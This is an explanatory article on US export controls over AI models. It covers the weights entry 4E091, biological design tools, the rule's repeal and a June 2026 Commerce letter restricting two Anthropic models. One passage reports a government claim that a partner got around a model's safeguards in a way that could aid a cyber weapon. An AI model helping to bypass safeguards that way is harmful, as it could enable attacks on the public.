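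BIS does not appear to have finalized, amended or withdrawn the rule since then. Miller & Chevalier's review, which covers the period through June 2026, reports no later change, though it describes BIS undoing most of an earlier interim rule on civilian firearms. In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the rule on AI model weights that it had published a day before the biotechnology rule. Its summary of that action, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does not mention laboratory instruments.

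## How did AI models themselves come under export control?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a narrow kind of AI software five years before it controlled any model's weights. In January 2020 it used the temporary code 0D521 to control programs specially designed to train neural networks to find objects, such as vehicles or houses, in satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a license to send these programs anywhere but Canada. Because the entry was limited to this task, it did not cover other AI software, including programs biologists were starting to use to predict protein structures.

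Biological models first got a numerical threshold in October 2023, in a reporting requirement rather than an export rule. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report how they trained, protected and tested their largest models. For most models, the requirement applied if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of the computing power used in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Companies could still export these models without a license. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

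### The entry for model weights

Five days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published the first export control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The control was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an interim final rule usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the largest AI models. BIS reasoned that anyone who has a model's weights can run a private copy and more easily remove its safeguards. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could spread them around the world.

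ECCN 4E091 covered a model's weights if the developer had used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model and had not published the weights. BIS showed exporters how to count these operations. In a simple network with N weights, passing one piece of training data forward takes 2N operations, and working back through the network to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND. Developers had to include later fine-tuning in the total, but not data collection.

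Entry 4E091 did not cover open-weight models. It also did not cover a private model that a company had adapted from an open-weight one, as long as the extra training stayed below a limit of at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

The threshold for closed models could also rise, because BIS saw little point in controlling a model when anyone could download a better one. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that open-weight model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a license.

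The license requirement applied worldwide. BIS would by default approve applications for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and deny those for everywhere else. A license exception allowed companies based in the United States or those 18 places to hold weights in most other countries if they met security conditions. A US developer could therefore keep its weights in its own data center in Brazil, but it would probably not get a license to send them to a Brazilian company.

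The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the rule imposed "no new restrictions" on access through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. It also waived the deemed export requirement for people who work for companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places, so a Chinese citizen at a US laboratory could handle the weights without a license. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on both points.

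### No separate threshold for biology

The AI Diffusion Rule set a single threshold in ECCN 4E091, 10²⁶ training operations, for every kind of model, including biological ones. BIS took its definition of model weights from Executive Order 14110 but left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and it did not explain why.

BIS did mention biological sequences in the preamble, where it warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons "by providing protocols and troubleshooting information". That description fits biological design tools poorly, because they typically return a sequence or a structure. It better fits large language models, which were also the models likely to pass 10²⁶ operations.

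BIS's formula shows how far below the threshold a typical design tool is. Suppose that a developer trains a protein model with 1 billion weights on 100 billion amino acids:

6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations

The developer would need more than 160,000 times as much computing power to reach 10²⁶ operations. The model would also be well under the executive order's biological threshold.

Even the largest biological models fell short of the threshold in 4E091, which was 10²⁶ training operations. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* describes Evo 2, a DNA model released in February 2025, as the largest at the time, with 40 billion weights and 2.25 × 10²⁴ training operations. That is more than 22 times the executive order's biological threshold but about 2% of the one in 4E091. By the same formula, Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, and a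 model of its size would have needed more than 400 trillion to reach 10²⁶. Evo 2's developers also published the weights, which would have kept the model outside the entry anyway.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations don't apply well to biological models. BIS argued that computing power is a reasonable proxy for performance because, for a fixed architecture, more of it generally produces a better model. That supports comparing one language model with another, but it doesn't show that a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations is less dangerous than a chatbot trained with 10²⁶. BIS also argued that controls on smaller models would be ineffective because those models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. This is a good argument about open biological models, but it is weaker for a closed model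 with no foreign equivalent, a case BIS did not discuss.

A biological tool could still have come under 4E091 through its connection to a larger model. A company that fine-tuned its closed frontier model on protein sequences had to count the original training as well. Under a technical note on synthetic data, if more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single AI model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If that AI model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count its training too. A small protein model trained partly on unpublished sequences from a closed frontier model could therefore have been counted as exceeding 10²⁶ operations. BIS was probably trying to stop developers from using a frontier model's output to train an imitation with less compute, but the note had no exception for biology.

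### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies never had to comply with 4E091 in practice. Two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. An agency can't remove a regulation with a press release, so the announcement left the rule in place, although many people thought it was gone.

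The formal repeal took another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was examining the press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

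On May 12, 2026, GAO decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had to submit its non-enforcement policy for the AI Diffusion Rule to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, because the promise not to enforce applied to every exporter and suspended duties that the rule would otherwise have imposed. GAO considered it too early to review the planned repeal. Until BIS completed that repeal, the rule remained legally in effect.

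GAO's decision meant that 4E091 was still part of the regulations, although it did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule. Exporters were relying on BIS's promise not to enforce it, and an agency can drop a promise more easily than it can write a new regulation.

According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to finish repealing the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) together describe the interim final rule that repealed it, which took effect on November 19, about seven weeks late. Repealing the whole rule also removes 4E091.

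### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, while 4E091 was still legally in effect, the Commerce Department used a different method to control two AI models. It sent the AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for specific transactions. Anthropic now needed a license before it could give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most capable models. The requirement applied both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

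BIS had sent such letters before, mostly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes them as private and often a first step toward a public rule. They usually concern dealings with particular customers. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because the letter covered foreign nationals everywhere and products that had needed no license the day before.

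The government was worried about cyberattacks, not biology. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, summarized both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The public cannot settle this dispute without the underlying evidence.

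Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on two legal grounds:

- **Section 744.22 of the EAR.** This section restricts exports that support military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It is a poor match for a ban on all foreign nationals, which also covered Canadians and Germans. Commerce did not explain in the letter how the models would help military intelligence anywhere.
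- **Section 1758(b)(1) of ECRA.** This provision on interim controls isn't limited to particular countries, so it fits the letter's breadth better. But the government would have to show that the agencies had already identified an emerging technology that includes these models.

Commerce eased the restrictions on June 26 and withdrew them on June 30. Anthropic restored the models the next day.

GAO had confirmed that the AI Diffusion Rule was still law. A month later, Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein both wrote as if it had already been repealed, which would have explained why Commerce did not use it. But the rule's control on model weights, 4E091, would have been of little use even if BIS had started to enforce it, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. BIS had also exempted foreign employees of US companies from its deemed export requirement.

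The letter is nevertheless more relevant to biological design tools than 4E091 was, because in it Commerce controlled two products by name, without a compute threshold or a technical description. If Commerce had valid legal grounds, it could name a closed protein model in the same way, no matter how little computing power was used to train the model.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

The letter restricted sending or taking the models out of the United States and releasing them to foreign nationals. Neither restriction obviously covers using a model remotely. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and only the answer is sent to the customer.

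Rozenshtein thinks the model's weights fit export law most clearly, because they are the technology. A control on weights alone would have applied to the foreign staff at Anthropic who work with them, but not to customers. It might also have kept some researchers from fixing the safeguards the government was worried about.

The government could instead argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology, for the same reasons that a new toxin sequence from a design tool might be. That is plausible for particular answers, but Commerce did not mention answers in the letter or list the controlled items that those answers might help someone make. To justify cutting off everyone, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

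Commerce's broadest argument would be that access amounts to a release of the model, because users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They send it an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this. Distillation does transfer capability, so remote access can do harm even when the weights are not shared.

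The existing rules still support the critics' position. Under the EAR, a release has to reveal technology or source code to someone, and BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees no weights, architecture or source code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service not subject to the EAR.

Harvard Law Review adds a comparison with object code, the compiled form of software. BIS excludes object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with a lot of work. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an ordinary chat one. The comparison helps only with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is still an export, although a remote user abroad doesn't receive object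 code either.

The government's earlier conduct also weakens its case. When BIS set conditions for approved foreign data centers in the AI Diffusion Rule, it stated that offering API access to AI models was "not prohibited" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025)). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled US technology. Rozenshtein takes that vote as a sign that the House thought existing law did not already cover such access.

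The argument against the letter based on the EAR's exclusion for published software is much weaker. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exclusion because so many people use its models. But Anthropic only sells access to Fable 5 and keeps the model itself private, so it has not published the model in the sense the exclusion requires.

### The Legion lawsuit and the November rule

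A customer took the question to court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, sells software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, which it builds with Anthropic's models. Legion's developers in Canada lost access when Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Legion sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Stanciuc (2026) reported the suit the next day in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*.

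Legion argued that cloud access to a model is not a release under either ECRA or the EAR. It asked the court to strike down the order and to block its enforcement during the case, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). The company called the harm "existential" because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which the government may not restrict under the statute behind most US sanctions. That argument is plainly weak because Commerce acted under ECRA, which has no such limit. ECRA also limits judicial review, so Legion would have had trouble even with its better arguments.

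A week after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the restrictions the company wanted the court to block. The court may therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether remote use is an export, and it does not appear to have ruled on that question yet.

BIS returned to remote access in the same November rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, this time for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that it has become easier to use advanced US chips remotely, and that the rule is meant to keep anyone from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced computing hardware used in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, other arms-embargoed countries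 or Macau. BIS could do this without declaring that renting a chip remotely is an export, because the hardware has to be shipped to the data center, whereas there is no equivalent shipment when a customer abroad uses a model that runs on a server in the United States.
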